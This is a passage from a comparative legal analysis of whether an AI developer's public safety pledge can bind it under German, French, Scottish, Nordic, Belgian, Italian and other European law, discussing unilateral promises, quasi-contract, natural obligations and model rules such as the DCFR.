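A norm binds because it is law, and private standards are almost never law. German courts have used the International Ski Federation's rules for skiers to decide accident cases, but only after asking whether the rules were generally accepted in the way customary law is. AI safety frameworks are a few years old and differ between developers, so a claimant would struggle to argue that they are custom.

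A contract binds the parties to whatever standard they have put into it. Leyens and Beckers agree on this, but Leyens wants firmer evidence. In his view, a court should read an outside standard into a contract only if there are sufficient signs that the parties wanted it. Common industry practice is not enough, because the parties may have chosen the legal minimum to save money. If the hospital group paid noticeably more than the market rate, however, this would suggest that it was buying the safeguards as well as the model.

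It then matters which version of the standard applies. Leyens starts from the rule that a contract fixes the standard as it stood when the parties agreed, so later changes do not alter the duty. In a 1998 case, however, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held a producer to the new version of a technical standard, where the change had been public knowledge when the parties signed. Developers might rely on this decision, since they all announce that they will revise their frameworks. But an independent body usually writes a technical standard. If a developer's own revisions counted automatically, the developer could change its own obligation, and a court should want clear agreement before it accepts that.

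The third mechanism, the charter, concerns membership of an association. Leyens's example is a credit rating agency that signs a contract as a member of a professional body with strict standards. The agency then owes its client a duty to follow those standards as they develop. It may leave the body but must tell its clients, who should then be able to terminate their contracts. A developer that advertised its membership of an AI safety association in the same way would owe its customers the same duties. The developer wrote the sample pledge itself and published it on its own website, with no association involved.

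That leaves disclosure, which covers statements to the public at large. Leyens holds that if neither statute nor contract obliges a company to follow a standard, its announcement that it intends to follow the standard binds it only until it properly withdraws the announcement. He calls this a revocable commitment.

His main illustration is the German Corporate Governance Code, a set of recommendations on how to run a listed company. No parliament enacted the code, and companies may depart from it. Since 2002, however, statute has required every listed company to declare each year whether it complies. German shareholders also vote at each annual meeting on whether to approve the management's conduct. According to Leyens, the Federal Court of Justice held in two judgments of February and September 2009, the first concerning Deutsche Bank, that shareholders can have this approval set aside if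 the declaration was false or incomplete and nobody corrected it before the meeting.

The judgments are the best German authority for taking a company's public statement about voluntary rules seriously, but they help a claimant relying on a safety pledge only a little. A statute required the companies to make the declaration. The people protected were shareholders, who already had a legal relationship with the company, and they obtained the annulment of a vote, not an order to follow the code. The companies were at fault for leaving an incorrect statement in place, so a company that changed its mind and said so in time would not have breached its duty.

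Applied to the sample pledge, this means the developer should either keep its promise or publicly withdraw it before acting against it. Leyens also proposes that a company which has advertised its compliance should have to give the court plausible information about the steps it took, because outsiders can seldom see whether a company followed its own procedures. The claimant would still have to prove the breach and would need a legal basis for the claim, such as liability for careless statements. Leyens regards this as no more than holding people to their word, and cites Blackstone's remark that a professional who hangs a sign over the door must be ready to meet the expectations it raises.

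A revocable commitment may fail when it is most needed. A developer with a finished model beyond T, and with competitors close behind, could withdraw the pledge and release the model the same day. Doing so would damage its reputation, which may sometimes be enough to deter it, but no member of the public could object under German contract law. The hospital group could object if its contract made the pledge a term and did not let the developer change that term alone, because editing a web page does not amend a contract.

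## When can a company bind itself alone under French law?

French law has no counterpart to the German contract requirement in § 311(1) BGB. French judges have held mail-order companies, employers and private individuals to their promises, sometimes without looking for a contract. French lawyers use the term *engagement unilatéral de volonté*, or unilateral undertaking, for an obligation that a debtor creates by its own will alone. Since 2016 the Civil Code has contained wording that may cover such undertakings, and a claimant relying on the sample pledge would start there.

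### The wording of the Civil Code

The text of the French law of obligations had hardly changed since 1804, although judges had reinterpreted much of it. In February 2016 the government rewrote the text by ordinance. The Ministère de la Justice's official explanation, *Rapport au Président de la République relatif à l'ordonnance no 2016-131* (2016), describes most of the new text as a restatement of settled case law.

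The *Ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016* (2016) opens this part of the code with three articles. Under article 1100, obligations arise from juridical acts, from juridical facts or from statute alone. A juridical act is something people do to change their legal position, such as signing a lease. A juridical fact is an event that has legal consequences whether or not anyone wanted them, such as a car accident. Article 1100-1 defines juridical acts as expressions of will intended to produce legal effects, and says they may be "conventionnels ou unilatéraux", meaning made by agreement or by one person. The rules on contracts apply to both kinds as far as that makes sense. The second paragraph of article 1100 adds that an obligation may arise when someone voluntarily performs a duty of conscience towards others, or promises to perform one.

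The argument for a general power to bind oneself is that obligations arise from juridical acts and one person can perform a juridical act alone, so one person can create an obligation alone. The Ministère de la Justice read article 1100-1 this way. It wrote that the article includes the unilateral undertaking, which it defined as an act that creates an obligation for its author by the author's will alone. A 2021 textbook published by Ellipses likewise attributes the current recognition of the unilateral undertaking to this article.

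Sceptics answer that Article 1100-1 would be accurate even if no unilateral act ever bound its author to perform anything. When Anna makes a will, she transfers property, and when Ben resigns, he ends a contract. Both act alone, but neither takes on an obligation by doing so. On the sceptics' reading, the code recognises a few cases in which a unilateral promise is binding, such as the promise to perform a duty of conscience, and leaves open whether such promises bind in general.

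The code's separate paragraph on promises to perform a duty of conscience gives the sceptics some support, because it would hardly have been needed if every serious promise were binding. But that paragraph restates a particular line of cases, and it also covers people who perform such a duty without promising anything, so it would have had a purpose anyway. The ministry's explanation is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but it is not part of the code and judges may depart from it.

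The dispute makes only a limited difference to the sample pledge. The generous reading would free the claimant from having to show acceptance, which is an advantage over English and German law. But the rules of contract law would also apply, including those on conditions that depend on the debtor's own will. The claimant would still need evidence that the developer intended to be bound, because article 1100-1 covers only a will to produce legal effects, and the developer could reply that it meant to describe its plans. The claimant would also have to explain to whom the obligation was owed. French judges dealt with both the question of intention and the question of who was owed the obligation in cases before the reform.

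### Prize letters

In May 1990 the mail-order company Inter-Selection sent a customer a certificate listing twelve numbers, all of them winners, and stating that one was his. He scratched the card, found the sum of 150,000 francs and claimed it, along with a car for having replied in time. The company answered that his number had only been entered in a preliminary draw. The appeal court in Douai found that the company had undertaken to pay. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, let that judgment stand in *1re chambre civile, 28 mars 1995, n° 93-12.678* (1995).

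Mestre's title, *Un superbe exemple d'engagement unilatéral retenu à la charge d'une entreprise* (1995), suggests that he welcomed the decision as a fine example of a unilateral undertaking. The Cour de cassation was more reserved. It held that the certificate and the covering letter had needed interpretation, which was a matter for the Douai judges, but it did not lay down a rule that a company can bind itself alone.

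A customer in a similar case lost in 1999. Mazeaud (2002) explains in *D'une source, l'autre* that the appeal judges had found the documents too equivocal to show that the company had a definite will to bind itself. He concludes that a unilateral undertaking depends on the firmness and precision of the promisor's will. Other judges held instead that the customer had accepted an offer by returning the slip. Still others treated the false announcement as a wrong and awarded damages, which usually came to much less than the prize because the customer had suffered little harm beyond disappointment.

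The critic Savaux objected that a company that sends the same letter to everybody plainly does not want to give each recipient a prize. Mazeaud thinks the objection is sound but would qualify it, because judges assess the firmness of a promise from the documents, and a company cannot avoid being bound by proving that it privately intended something else. Judges would treat a developer that published the sample pledge the same way. Internal emails showing that its managers regarded the pledge as public relations would not help it much if the published words were firm.

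The Cour de cassation tried to settle the matter in *Chambre mixte, 6 septembre 2002, n° 98-22.981* (2002), decided by a mixed chamber, a panel it convenes when its divisions disagree. Another mail-order company, Maison française de distribution, had sent a man two documents that repeated his name and announced in large letters that he had won 105,750 francs. He returned the validation slip and heard nothing. The Paris appeal court awarded him 5,000 francs in damages and gave one franc to the consumer association that had joined the case. The Cour de cassation upheld the association's award but quashed the man's. It held that an organiser who announces a win to a named person without making the element of chance apparent must deliver the prize. Neither side had raised this ground.

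The court based this duty on quasi-contract, in which the law attaches an obligation to a voluntary act without any agreement. If a storm damages Anna's roof while she is abroad and Ben has it repaired, she may have to reimburse him. The duty in the lottery cases likewise does not depend on what the company wanted. However, the claimant must have been misled. In the companion case, *Chambre mixte, 6 septembre 2002, n° 98-14.397* (2002), a man had tried to profit from a supposed win that he knew was not his, and the court accepted that his action was abusive. The Cour de cassation has continued to apply the rule. In *1re chambre civile, 19 mars 2015, n° 13-27.414* (2015), it held a company to an announced prize because the company's documents did not reveal the element of chance on a first reading.

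Mazeaud was not persuaded by quasi-contract as the new basis. Traditionally, a quasi-contract compensates someone who has acted for another person's benefit. The mail-order company had acted for its own benefit, and the customer had given it almost nothing. In Mazeaud's view, the court had therefore turned a means of restoring balance into a penalty for empty promises. He would have preferred a principle of coherence, under which companies may not contradict themselves to escape their commitments.

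Article 1300 of the reformed code defines quasi-contracts as purely voluntary acts that create an obligation for a person who benefits from them without being entitled to, and sometimes for the person who acts. It names three quasi-contracts "governed by this sub-title": managing another person's affairs, receiving a payment that was not due, and unjustified enrichment. This wording suggests that there are others. The *Rapport sur la responsabilité des sociétés et de leurs dirigeants* (2020) draws that inference. It was published by the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, a committee of lawyers who advise the Paris financial centre. In the committee's view, judges have some room to create new quasi-contracts, and a company's published commitments on sustainable development could be one. A member of the working group recorded reservations.

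Quasi-contract would help a claimant against a developer in one respect, because the court would not have to find that the developer intended to be bound. But the lottery rule otherwise fits the sample pledge as badly as the German rule on prize notices, because the developer has not written to a particular person or announced a prize.

The nearest thing to an extension is a 2015 judgment of a local court in Lyon, which the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris cites. An advertising company had promised, through a quality label on its website, that its services would comply with the regulations. Relying on the old article on quasi-contracts, the court found that the company had broken a "voluntary, unilateral and public" commitment to respect the rules on advertising signs. This clearly resembles a safety pledge, but a first-instance judgment carries little authority, and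 the company had promised only to obey rules that already applied to it.

### A duty of conscience

A natural obligation is a duty of conscience that has no legal force in French law until the debtor performs it or promises to. For example, French law does not require adult siblings to support each other, but judges have accepted that they may have a duty of conscience to do so. If Ben promises his sister Anna €500 a month while she is ill, she can sue him for it. If he pays without having promised, he cannot recover the money.

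Lawyers used to explain the enforceability of a promise to perform a natural obligation as a novation, in which a new obligation replaces an old one. The First Civil Chamber of the Cour de cassation rejected that explanation on 10 October 1995. A man had won a large sum on a horse race and had promised a share to the colleague who placed the bet for him. The court held that the winner's unilateral undertaking to perform his natural obligation made the promise enforceable. According to the Ministère de la Justice, the second paragraph of article 1100 of the Civil Code now codifies this line of cases. That paragraph contains the code's clearest example of a promise that binds without acceptance.

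The promisor must give the undertaking knowingly. In a later ruling, reproduced in a Panthéon-Sorbonne course file, a man had undertaken to honour a legacy that the deceased had made only orally. Such a legacy has no legal force, but an heir may feel morally bound to honour it. The Cour de cassation upheld the undertaking because he had given it knowingly, and noted that he had not claimed to have made it by mistake.

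A developer could therefore be bound by the sample pledge if preventing a catastrophe is a "duty of conscience towards others". In ordinary language it surely is, since few people would say that a company is morally free to release a model it believes could help someone make a biological weapon. The Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, following the law professor Muriel Fabre-Magnan, considers that a duty of conscience would not be hard to establish for a company that had violated human rights or seriously damaged the environment. Even a "soft" commitment on such matters could then amount to a promise to perform the duty, and so be enforceable.

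On this reading, moral language would help the claimant. Under most of the doctrines discussed so far, a developer that speaks of its responsibility to humanity can argue that it was expressing values, not taking on a legal obligation. Under article 1100, the same words would be evidence of the duty of conscience that the developer promises to perform.

The committee's examples, however, involve companies that have already caused harm. If a factory has poisoned a village's water, it obviously owes the villagers something in conscience. The developer in the sample pledge has not yet harmed anybody. Conscience can require people to prevent harm as well as repair it, so a court could extend the idea to the developer's pledge without distorting the text. But in each decided case the promise went to a particular person, such as a colleague or a relative, whose connection with the promisor explained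 why the promisor owed them a duty of conscience. A duty to spare humanity a catastrophe is weightier than a duty to share a racing win, but it does not identify anyone in particular who could sue.

The developer could also argue that the duty is not a natural obligation, because the law already enforces it. French law makes people liable for harm they cause by negligence, and a company that released a model it knew to be dangerous might well be negligent. Article 1100 could still apply where the pledge goes beyond ordinary care, for instance by requiring safeguard S at a threshold that many competent people consider harmless. The developer would then say that no duty of conscience is so specific. The racing case suggests an answer, because the winner could hardly have known from conscience alone exactly what percentage to give his colleague, yet he owed the share once he had promised it.

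The text of article 1100 does not exclude companies, although it could seem odd to attribute a conscience to one. French writers on corporate responsibility readily speak of companies' moral duties. Desbarats and Jazottes (2012), in *La responsabilité sociale des entreprises*, quote the view that economic actors now have a moral duty to contribute to the common good.

Finally, a claimant might rely on the other half of the paragraph, on voluntary performance. The Ministère de la Justice wrote that a natural obligation becomes a civil one when the debtor begins to perform it. A developer that held back two earlier models until safeguards were ready has arguably begun to perform. Inferring that it must also hold back every later model would be a stretch, because each release is a separate decision and the main practical effect of voluntary performance is that the debtor cannot undo what it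 has already performed.

### A promise labelled "exclusively moral"

A developer that writes that its commitments have no legal force may still be bound by them, as a dispute between two French clothing companies shows. Créations Nelson, which owned the brand Comptoir des Cotonniers, had accused Camaieu International of copying its designs. In a settlement in November 2001, Camaieu undertook not to copy Nelson's products. The text described this as an "exclusively moral" commitment whose breach would not count as a failure to perform the agreement.

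A few weeks later the two were in dispute again. One of the garments Camaieu had copied was not original enough for legal protection, so Nelson had to rely on the undertaking for that garment. Camaieu replied that a court cannot enforce a purely moral promise. The Cour de cassation disagreed in *Chambre commerciale, 23 janvier 2007, n° 05-13.189* (2007). It held that Camaieu had expressed an unequivocal and deliberate will to bind itself to its competitor by undertaking "even morally" not to copy, and that the clause was legally binding.

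Mestre and Fages (2007), in *L'article 1134 du code civil et la pesée juridique des mots*, read the decision as a sign that judges, not the parties, decide where the line between law and morality falls. They find it particularly far-reaching because Camaieu had taken care to call its promise moral, and they suspect that the context of the settlement influenced the court. They compare it with a ruling from the following month on how strictly to read a promise. Some shareholders had promised to see to it that a company's cash needs were met "au mieux", or as well as possible, for a year. The appeal court thought they owed only reasonable efforts, but the Cour de cassation held that they had to achieve the result.

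Both decisions would help someone who relied on the sample pledge. "We will not release" is a promise of a result, which is a firmer commitment than "au mieux". A sentence elsewhere in the safety framework describing the document as voluntary or aspirational would not automatically defeat the pledge.

Camaieu made its promise in a signed settlement with Nelson, which agreed to the terms and ended a lawsuit in return. The court therefore had to decide whether calling a contractual commitment "moral" deprived it of force, not whether a promise binds when nobody has accepted it. Commentators sometimes overlook this difference. The Cour de cassation found that Camaieu had expressed a will to be bound, and it did not mention precision. Yet the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris cites the case as recognising that a moral commitment can bind without any such expressed will if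 it is precise enough. A claimant can use the decision against a disclaimer, but needs another basis for arguing that an unaccepted promise binds.

### What an employer promises its staff

Employment is the area where French judges have gone furthest in enforcing one-sided promises. If an employer announces that everyone will receive a bonus in December, the staff can claim it without having agreed to anything. Desbarats and Jazottes explain that the Cour de cassation accepted such undertakings to give legal force to employers' acts that create legitimate expectations among staff but fit none of the traditional sources of labour law. The undertaking must meet several conditions, including that it gives employees an advantage or a guarantee.

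In March 2013 La Poste, the French postal company, published a human resources bulletin that closely resembles a safety pledge. It required two full years between successive reorganisations of a service. The rule originally ran until January 2016, but La Poste extended it several times, most recently in December 2019, when it set a new end date of 31 December 2020. La Poste introduced a transitional organisation at one of its sites in September 2020 and planned another change there for February 2021, about five months later.

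The site's health and safety committee and a trade union went to court, and the Versailles appeal court suspended the reorganisation until September 2022. It reasoned that La Poste had applied the two-year rule without interruption since at least 2013, so the rule had become an established workplace practice. To end such a practice, an employer must

- inform the staff representatives,
- inform each employee concerned individually, and
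- give sufficient notice.

La Poste had done none of this. In *Chambre sociale, 3 avril 2024, n° 22-16.937* (2024), the Cour de cassation quashed the judgment. The rule came from the bulletins, and the last of them had set an end date. A fixed-term undertaking expires on its end date without the employer having to notify anyone, so La Poste was free to reorganise in February 2021.

La Poste won because its promise had expired, and the court did not doubt that the promise had been binding until then. Without an end date, the promise would have continued to bind La Poste until it completed the three steps, which French courts also require for ending an open-ended undertaking.

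If an American developer's Paris subsidiary sent its engineers a safety policy containing the sample pledge, the engineers would have several advantages over the general public. The subsidiary would have addressed the policy to them, so there would be definite creditors. They would not need to show that they had accepted it. If the policy had no end date, the subsidiary could not end it by changing a web page. In Germany, that would probably be enough to end a pledge to the public under Leyens's theory of revocable commitments.

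The main obstacle is that the pledge must give the staff an advantage or guarantee. La Poste's two-year rule protected postal workers from having their jobs rearranged too often. The sample pledge protects engineers from a dangerous model only in the way it protects everybody else. They could argue that it guarantees they will not have to take part in a reckless release, and that some of them took the job for that reason. A labour court might be sympathetic, but it would have to interpret "guarantee" quite broadly. It would be much easier to enforce a clause stating that nobody will lose pay or promotion for refusing to work on a release that breaches the policy, since that plainly concerns the employees' own position.

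Who made the promise also matters. If the subsidiary only forwarded a link to its parent's safety framework, it could argue that it promised nothing itself. If it did adopt the policy, it might still have no control over releases, because the parent decides on them in California. The engineers would then have a right against a company that cannot perform the most important part of its promise.

Other legal routes for employees look less promising. Desbarats and Jazottes note that companies seldom write ethical charters into employment contracts, because every revision of the charter would then have to follow the rules on modifying those contracts. Courts more often treat charters as part of the company's internal rules, but those rules mostly govern employees' conduct and give them little they can enforce against the employer.

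### French writing on ethical charters

French scholars have debated for more than twenty years whether outsiders can enforce the ethical charters that companies publish. According to the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, François-Guy Trébulle argued in 2003 that a sufficiently precise declaration in such a charter recognises an obligation, even if the company has stated that it is not a legal commitment. He also pointed out that companies profit from these promises, because customers buy more and partners come forward with confidence. The committee thinks judges could take this profit into account.

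Desbarats and Jazottes likewise consider the unilateral undertaking an interesting way to analyse a charter, given what the public now expects of companies. Their argument from contract law is stronger. French courts tend to give contractual force to a business's catalogues, brochures and leaflets, and Desbarats and Jazottes see no reason to treat an ethical charter differently. A French hospital group that had bought access to a model could therefore argue that the pledge was part of its contract, much as Beckers proposes for Germany. If the developer had never meant to keep the pledge, the group might also argue that fraud had induced it to sign.

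The committee that collected these theories included the unilateral undertaking, the natural obligation and the quasi-contract among its possible grounds, but described the list as prospective rather than current law. It also noted that judges would have to decide the effect of any reservations a company had attached to its declaration.

The Versailles Court of Appeal gave the most important decision against enforcement on 22 March 2013. The Palestine Liberation Organization and a French association supporting the Palestinians had sued companies in the Alstom and Veolia groups over their part in building the Jerusalem tramway. They relied partly on the companies' codes of ethics and their membership of the Global Compact, a United Nations initiative on responsible business. The court held that these texts express values that companies want their staff to apply, and that they contain recommendations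 and rules of conduct but create no obligations to third parties who might demand compliance.

According to the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, the codes in the tramway case contained only values, and a company is much more likely to be liable if it breaks a precise commitment. It mentions a company that promised on its website to stop investing in any business with more than 30% of its revenue linked to carbon. The sample pledge also sets a threshold and a consequence, so it would count as precise. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be closer to the borderline.

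Besides precision, the Versailles court considered for whose benefit the company had committed itself, and even the 30% promise names no beneficiary. Most of the French literature is about whether the company meant its words seriously, and less of it covers who becomes the company's creditor.

Larouer (2024), in *Codes de conduite*, is sceptical for a broader reason. She holds that codes companies adopt on their own initiative have no legal force of their own, because they are not binding in form and because a private company lacks the legitimacy to make law. The legitimacy argument seems stronger against a code that regulates other people than against a promise, which restricts only the company that makes it. It is harder to answer her finding that the many legal categories scholars have proposed for codes, including the natural obligation, the unilateral undertaking and the quasi-contract,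 have been applied more in academic writing than in judgments.

She does find that codes have clear effects when companies include them in supplier contracts. In three decisions between 2019 and 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal accepted that a customer could abruptly end an established business relationship because the supplier had seriously breached its ethical commitments. Outsiders, however, have rarely managed to use such codes against the French companies that wrote them.

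## Which other European legal systems enforce a promise nobody accepted?

French law has not settled whether every serious promise can bind its maker without acceptance. In Scotland, the Nordic countries and Belgium, such promises can generally do so. Italy, Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Spain require agreement but allow a few exceptions, much as Germany does for promises of reward. The difference matters for the sample pledge because it requests no act that could count as acceptance.

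### Scotland

The Scottish rule goes back to the seventeenth-century judge James Dalrymple, Viscount Stair. According to Max-EuP 2012, he distinguished an offer, which depends on acceptance, from a *pollicitatio*, which depends on someone performing a stated act, as with a public reward. A promise in the strict sense depends on neither and binds at once. If Anna, now living in Glasgow, signs a note promising Ben her bicycle on Friday, he can demand it that day even if he never replied.

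Anna has to sign something because section 1(2)(a)(ii) of the Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995 requires a written document for a gratuitous unilateral obligation, except one undertaken in the course of business. A developer that publishes rules for releasing its own products is surely acting in the course of business, so an unsigned web page would be enough.

Scottish judges have been less willing than Stair to enforce unilateral promises. MacQueen (2016), in *Unilateral Promises*, finds that they have generally taken a restrictive approach, though they have occasionally enforced a promise in a commercial case. He regards *Regus (Maxim) Ltd v Bank of Scotland* (2013) as the authoritative restatement of the law. In that case, a bank had written that it held the money for a landlord's contribution to fitting out an office. The tenant sued on the letter and lost because the judges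 found no promise in it to pay the tenant. Two years later, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Carlyle*, the UK Supreme Court decided for a property developer whose bank had told him by telephone that his funding was approved. He had bought land relying on the call, and the bank then refused him the money to build. MacQueen thinks this decision seriously challenges the Scottish courts' caution.

The sample pledge falls between the two cases. "We will not release" is a statement about future conduct, which is more than the tenant in *Regus* could point to. But the bank in *Carlyle* was talking to one customer about his own loan, while the developer has published a sentence for anyone to read. In *Promise and Donation in Louisiana and Comparative Law*, the Edinburgh law lecturer Martin Hogg defines a promise as a commitment to a future performance, or to withhold one, in favour of another person.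 This definition covers a developer that holds back a model, but a claimant would still have to show in whose favour the developer promised to do so.

A Scottish court would also be unlikely to read a pledge beyond its wording. Hogg (2010), in *Promise*, notes that Scots law traditionally construes promises strictly, and that it would be unusual to imply one promise from an express promise of a different kind. A claimant could not easily argue that a pledge about releasing a model also covers training it.

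Scotland's law of contract formation may change. The Scottish Parliament (2025) published a briefing in October 2025 on a contract bill that grew out of many years of work by the Scottish Law Commission. Brown (2026), in *Engaging with Engagement*, argues that Stair's account of voluntary obligations is a better basis for reform than the Commission's proposals.

### The Nordic promise theory

Nordic lawyers treat a contract itself as a set of promises, an approach called the *løfte* (promise) theory. In an exchange, each side's promise is conditional on the other's. If Anna offers Ben her bicycle for £100 and gives him until Friday to decide, she has made a conditional promise and cannot withdraw it on Wednesday. Under English law, she could withdraw it unless Ben had paid to keep the offer open. When the promisor wants nothing in return, as with a gift or a public reward, the promise is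 unconditional and the person it is owed to can enforce it without accepting it.

Under a Swedish act of 1936, a promise to give away movable property binds the donor only if it is in a document handed to the recipient or the donor meant it to become publicly known. A company that announces a donation on television therefore cannot avoid its promise on the ground that it signed nothing. The act does not apply to the sample pledge, which does not promise a gift, but it is a rare example of a legislature treating publicity as a reason to enforce a promise.

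A Nordic court would not require anyone to have accepted the sample pledge. The developer could still argue that it had only described its policy, or that it had made no promise to the claimant.

### Belgium

Belgium has the most recent legislation. Book 5 of its new Civil Code, which covers obligations, entered into force on 1 January 2023 (Jafferali, 2026, *Interpretation and Characterisation of Contracts in the New Belgian Civil Code*). According to the official commentary on the bill, published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the second paragraph of article 5.125 expressly recognises an undertaking by unilateral will. The drafters were codifying decisions of the Belgian Court of Cassation from 1980 onwards. A claimant in Belgium therefore doesn't have to argue that the code recognises such undertakings, which French lawyers still dispute about their own code.

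A claimant must still prove that the other party made an undertaking, as the 1980 case shows. A contractor relied on circulars in which, he said, the minister of public works had committed himself to pay. The court found no undertaking because the minister had sent the circulars to heads of department in his own ministry and not to the contractor. Denoncin (2025) discusses the case in *La force obligatoire des codes de conduite*, a master's thesis at UCLouvain. He concludes that a corporate code of conduct binds a company only if the company itself declares its commitment to the outside world, which it can do by publishing the code on its own website. He doubts that an industry code binds a signatory that has never publicised its own adherence, and gives Meta and the EU code on disinformation as an example. A developer might raise the same objection if its only link to a safety pledge were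 its name on a government's list of signatories.

The company must also have intended legal consequences, and Belgian writers disagree about who has to prove this. Michel Coipel, following the eighteenth-century French jurist Pothier, would presume the intention unless the promisor clearly excluded it or the nature of the promise rules it out, as with a social invitation. Sophie Stijns would not presume it, because people are free not to bind themselves, and the Brussels Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 1984. Denoncin points out that the dispute affects the outcome only if the evidence leaves the judge in doubt. The sample pledge could easily create such doubt, since its wording is firm but does not mention legal liability.

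A company can avoid being bound by including a disclaimer. The Belgian company Umicore states that its code creates no rights for customers, suppliers or anyone else, and Denoncin accepts that such a code has no effect as a legal undertaking. This position is less favourable to claimants than the French decision about the "exclusively moral" promise, although that promise was part of a signed settlement.

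If the company hasn't said whether it meant to be legally bound, Denoncin would ask whether the claimant could legitimately believe that it did. He argues by analogy with promises made in jest, which can bind a promisor who misled the other side about how serious the promise was. The analogy is sensible, but is in some tension with Belgian law's preference for the promisor's actual intention. The Court of Cassation also held in October 2024 that no general principle requires respect for other people's legitimate expectations.

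Many claimants would fail even his test. Denoncin cites Jan Smits, who thinks that people buying cheap clothes from a familiar chain should not take its ethical code for a legal guarantee, while customers of a specialist fair-trade shop perhaps can. A hospital group that paid more for a developer's models because of their safeguards resembles the fair-trade customer, but someone who downloaded a free chatbot does not.

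Under article 5.126, the ordinary rules on contracts fill the gaps, and they would affect the sample pledge in several ways. The text printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives contains the following:

- Article 5.66 generally resolves a remaining doubt against the person who benefits from a clause. A developer could use this to argue for a narrow reading of "appropriate safeguards". The claimant might reply that the same article reads standard-form contracts against whoever drafted them, and the developer drafted the pledge alone.
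- Under article 5.72, a court presumes that a debtor who promised a result, as the sample pledge does, and failed to achieve it was at fault, unless the debtor proves force majeure.
- Article 5.75 allows either party to end an open-ended contract, but only on reasonable notice unless statute or the contract provides otherwise.

If judges applied the last rule to an open-ended pledge, the developer could not withdraw it and release the model the same day, as it could under Leyens's theory of revocable commitments in Germany. This considerable advantage, together with the express recognition in article 5.125, probably makes Belgian law the most promising system considered here. Denoncin still expects a claimant to struggle to prove what the developer promised, to whom, and with what intention.

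### Countries with a closed list

Article 1987 of the Italian Civil Code states the opposite principle, that a unilateral promise creates no obligation except in the cases the law allows. One of these exceptions, in article 1989, is wider than the German promise of reward because it covers a promise to the public in favour of anyone who is *in a certain situation*, as well as anyone who performs a certain action. Such a promise binds as soon as the promisor makes it public. A bookshop in Bologna that publicly promises a free dictionary to every first-year law student owes one to each of them, even though they have done nothing for it.

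This removes one of the two reasons the sample pledge fails in Germany. An Italian claimant need not have performed an act, but must still belong to a group the promise describes, and the pledge describes none. The developer could supply one by writing, "We promise every hospital in Italy that uses our models that we will not release a model beyond T without S." A court would have to accept that holding back a model is a performance in the hospitals' favour, which seems possible.

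The developer would then find it harder to revoke its promise than under German law. Article 1990 allows it to do so early only for a good reason, and it must announce the revocation in the same form as the promise or an equivalent one. It is doubtful whether a competitor's faster progress would qualify. However, a promise with no time limit lapses under article 1989 if nobody reports within a year that they are in the described situation.

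Italian law also has a simpler route for promises to a particular person. Under article 1333, a proposed contract that would oblige only the proposer can take effect without a reply from the other person. So a developer that wrote to an Italian hospital proposing to be bound by the sample pledge could be bound if the hospital did not refuse in time. Lawyers classify this as a contract, but the hospital would not have to do anything to accept it, just as with a binding promise.

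Austrian law is closer to German law. Under § 861 of the Civil Code (ABGB), a promise becomes a contract when the other person accepts it. § 860 makes an exception for a reward offered to the public, which the promisor can generally revoke under § 860a until someone has performed the act. The sample pledge fails for the same reasons as in Germany.

Džipković counts Switzerland, like Germany and Italy, among the countries that treat a public reward as a unilateral act. Article 8 of the Swiss Code of Obligations gives people who try for the reward more protection than German law does. If Anna revokes her notice about the cat after a neighbour has searched for a week, she must reimburse the neighbour's expenses up to the amount of the reward, unless she proves that the search would have failed. But this protection again covers people who act on a public promise only if the promise offered a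 reward for acting.

In the Netherlands, the drafters of the new Civil Code rejected a general rule of binding unilateral promises in the 1990s. Article 6:220 describes a public reward as an offer, which the promisor can revoke for serious reasons even if it has a fixed term. (Max-EuP 2012 gives the number as 6:120, but that article concerns the statutory rate of interest.) The rules on gifts are less strict. An ordinary promise of a gift does not require a notary, and under article 7:175 a named person who learns of an offered gift counts as having accepted it unless they promptly refuse. The sample pledge neither names a recipient nor transfers any of the developer's wealth, so the gift rules do not help to enforce it.

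Article 1089 of the Spanish Civil Code lists statute, contracts, quasi-contracts and wrongful acts as sources of obligations, but not promises. Max-EuP 2012 nevertheless includes Spain among the systems in which a public reward binds without acceptance. Applying this rule to a safety pledge would require the same leap as in Germany.

### Model rules that are not law

Legal academics have proposed a general rule for Europe. Article 2:107 of their commission's Principles of European Contract Law (PECL) reads: "A promise which is intended to be legally binding without acceptance is binding." The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) is a larger set of model rules, published in 2009 as the Study Group on a European Civil Code and Acquis Group's *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*. Its article II.-1:103(2) uses almost the same test for a valid unilateral undertaking.

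No parliament has enacted either text as law, so a claimant could not win by citing article 2:107 alone. A judge might still find the article useful when national law is uncertain.

Under Articles II.-4:301 to 303 of the DCFR, the promisor must intend to be legally bound, and the promise must be sufficiently certain. The promise must also reach the person addressed, or the promisor must publish it if it is addressed to the public. A court determines intention from the promisor's words and conduct as the addressee reasonably understood them, so secret reservations do not count. Anyone who does not want the benefit can reject it without undue delay, and the law then treats it as never having arisen. MacQueen thinks that requiring a private promise to reach the promisee may be too demanding in light of Scottish experience. This would not affect a claimant relying on the sample pledge, because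 the developer has put it on its website.

Some drafters did not treat the promise as an independent source of obligations. The Société de législation comparée, a French association for comparative law, points out that article 2:107 and a draft European code from Pavia, another academic project, both place unilateral undertakings under contract law. Under the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a voluntary obligation requires a contract.

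The sample pledge would have a fair chance under the DCFR. It is reasonably certain if T and S are, and publishing it meets the notice requirement. The claimant would still have to persuade the court that a reasonable reader would read it as a legal commitment and not just a statement of policy.

The EU has enacted a narrower rule for consumer guarantees. Under the 1999 directive on consumer sales, a guarantee bound the manufacturer or seller who gave it, on the terms stated in the guarantee and the related advertising. According to Max-EuP 2012, lawyers disputed whether such a guarantee was a binding promise or a contract, and it was usually treated as a contract in national systems because that fitted their existing categories.

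### Hogg's case for binding promises

Hogg thinks that European lawyers have neglected the promise and use contract for some transactions that promise would suit better. He examines several common transactions, including options, tenders, rewards, releases from debt and gifts, in which lawyers look for an agreement although only one person makes a commitment. In *Harvela v Royal Trust*, an English case from 1986, the owners of some shares invited two rivals to bid and undertook to accept the higher offer. English lawyers call that undertaking a unilateral contract. Hogg observes that it does not appear to need an acceptance, which suggests that even English law enforces some promises as unilateral contracts.

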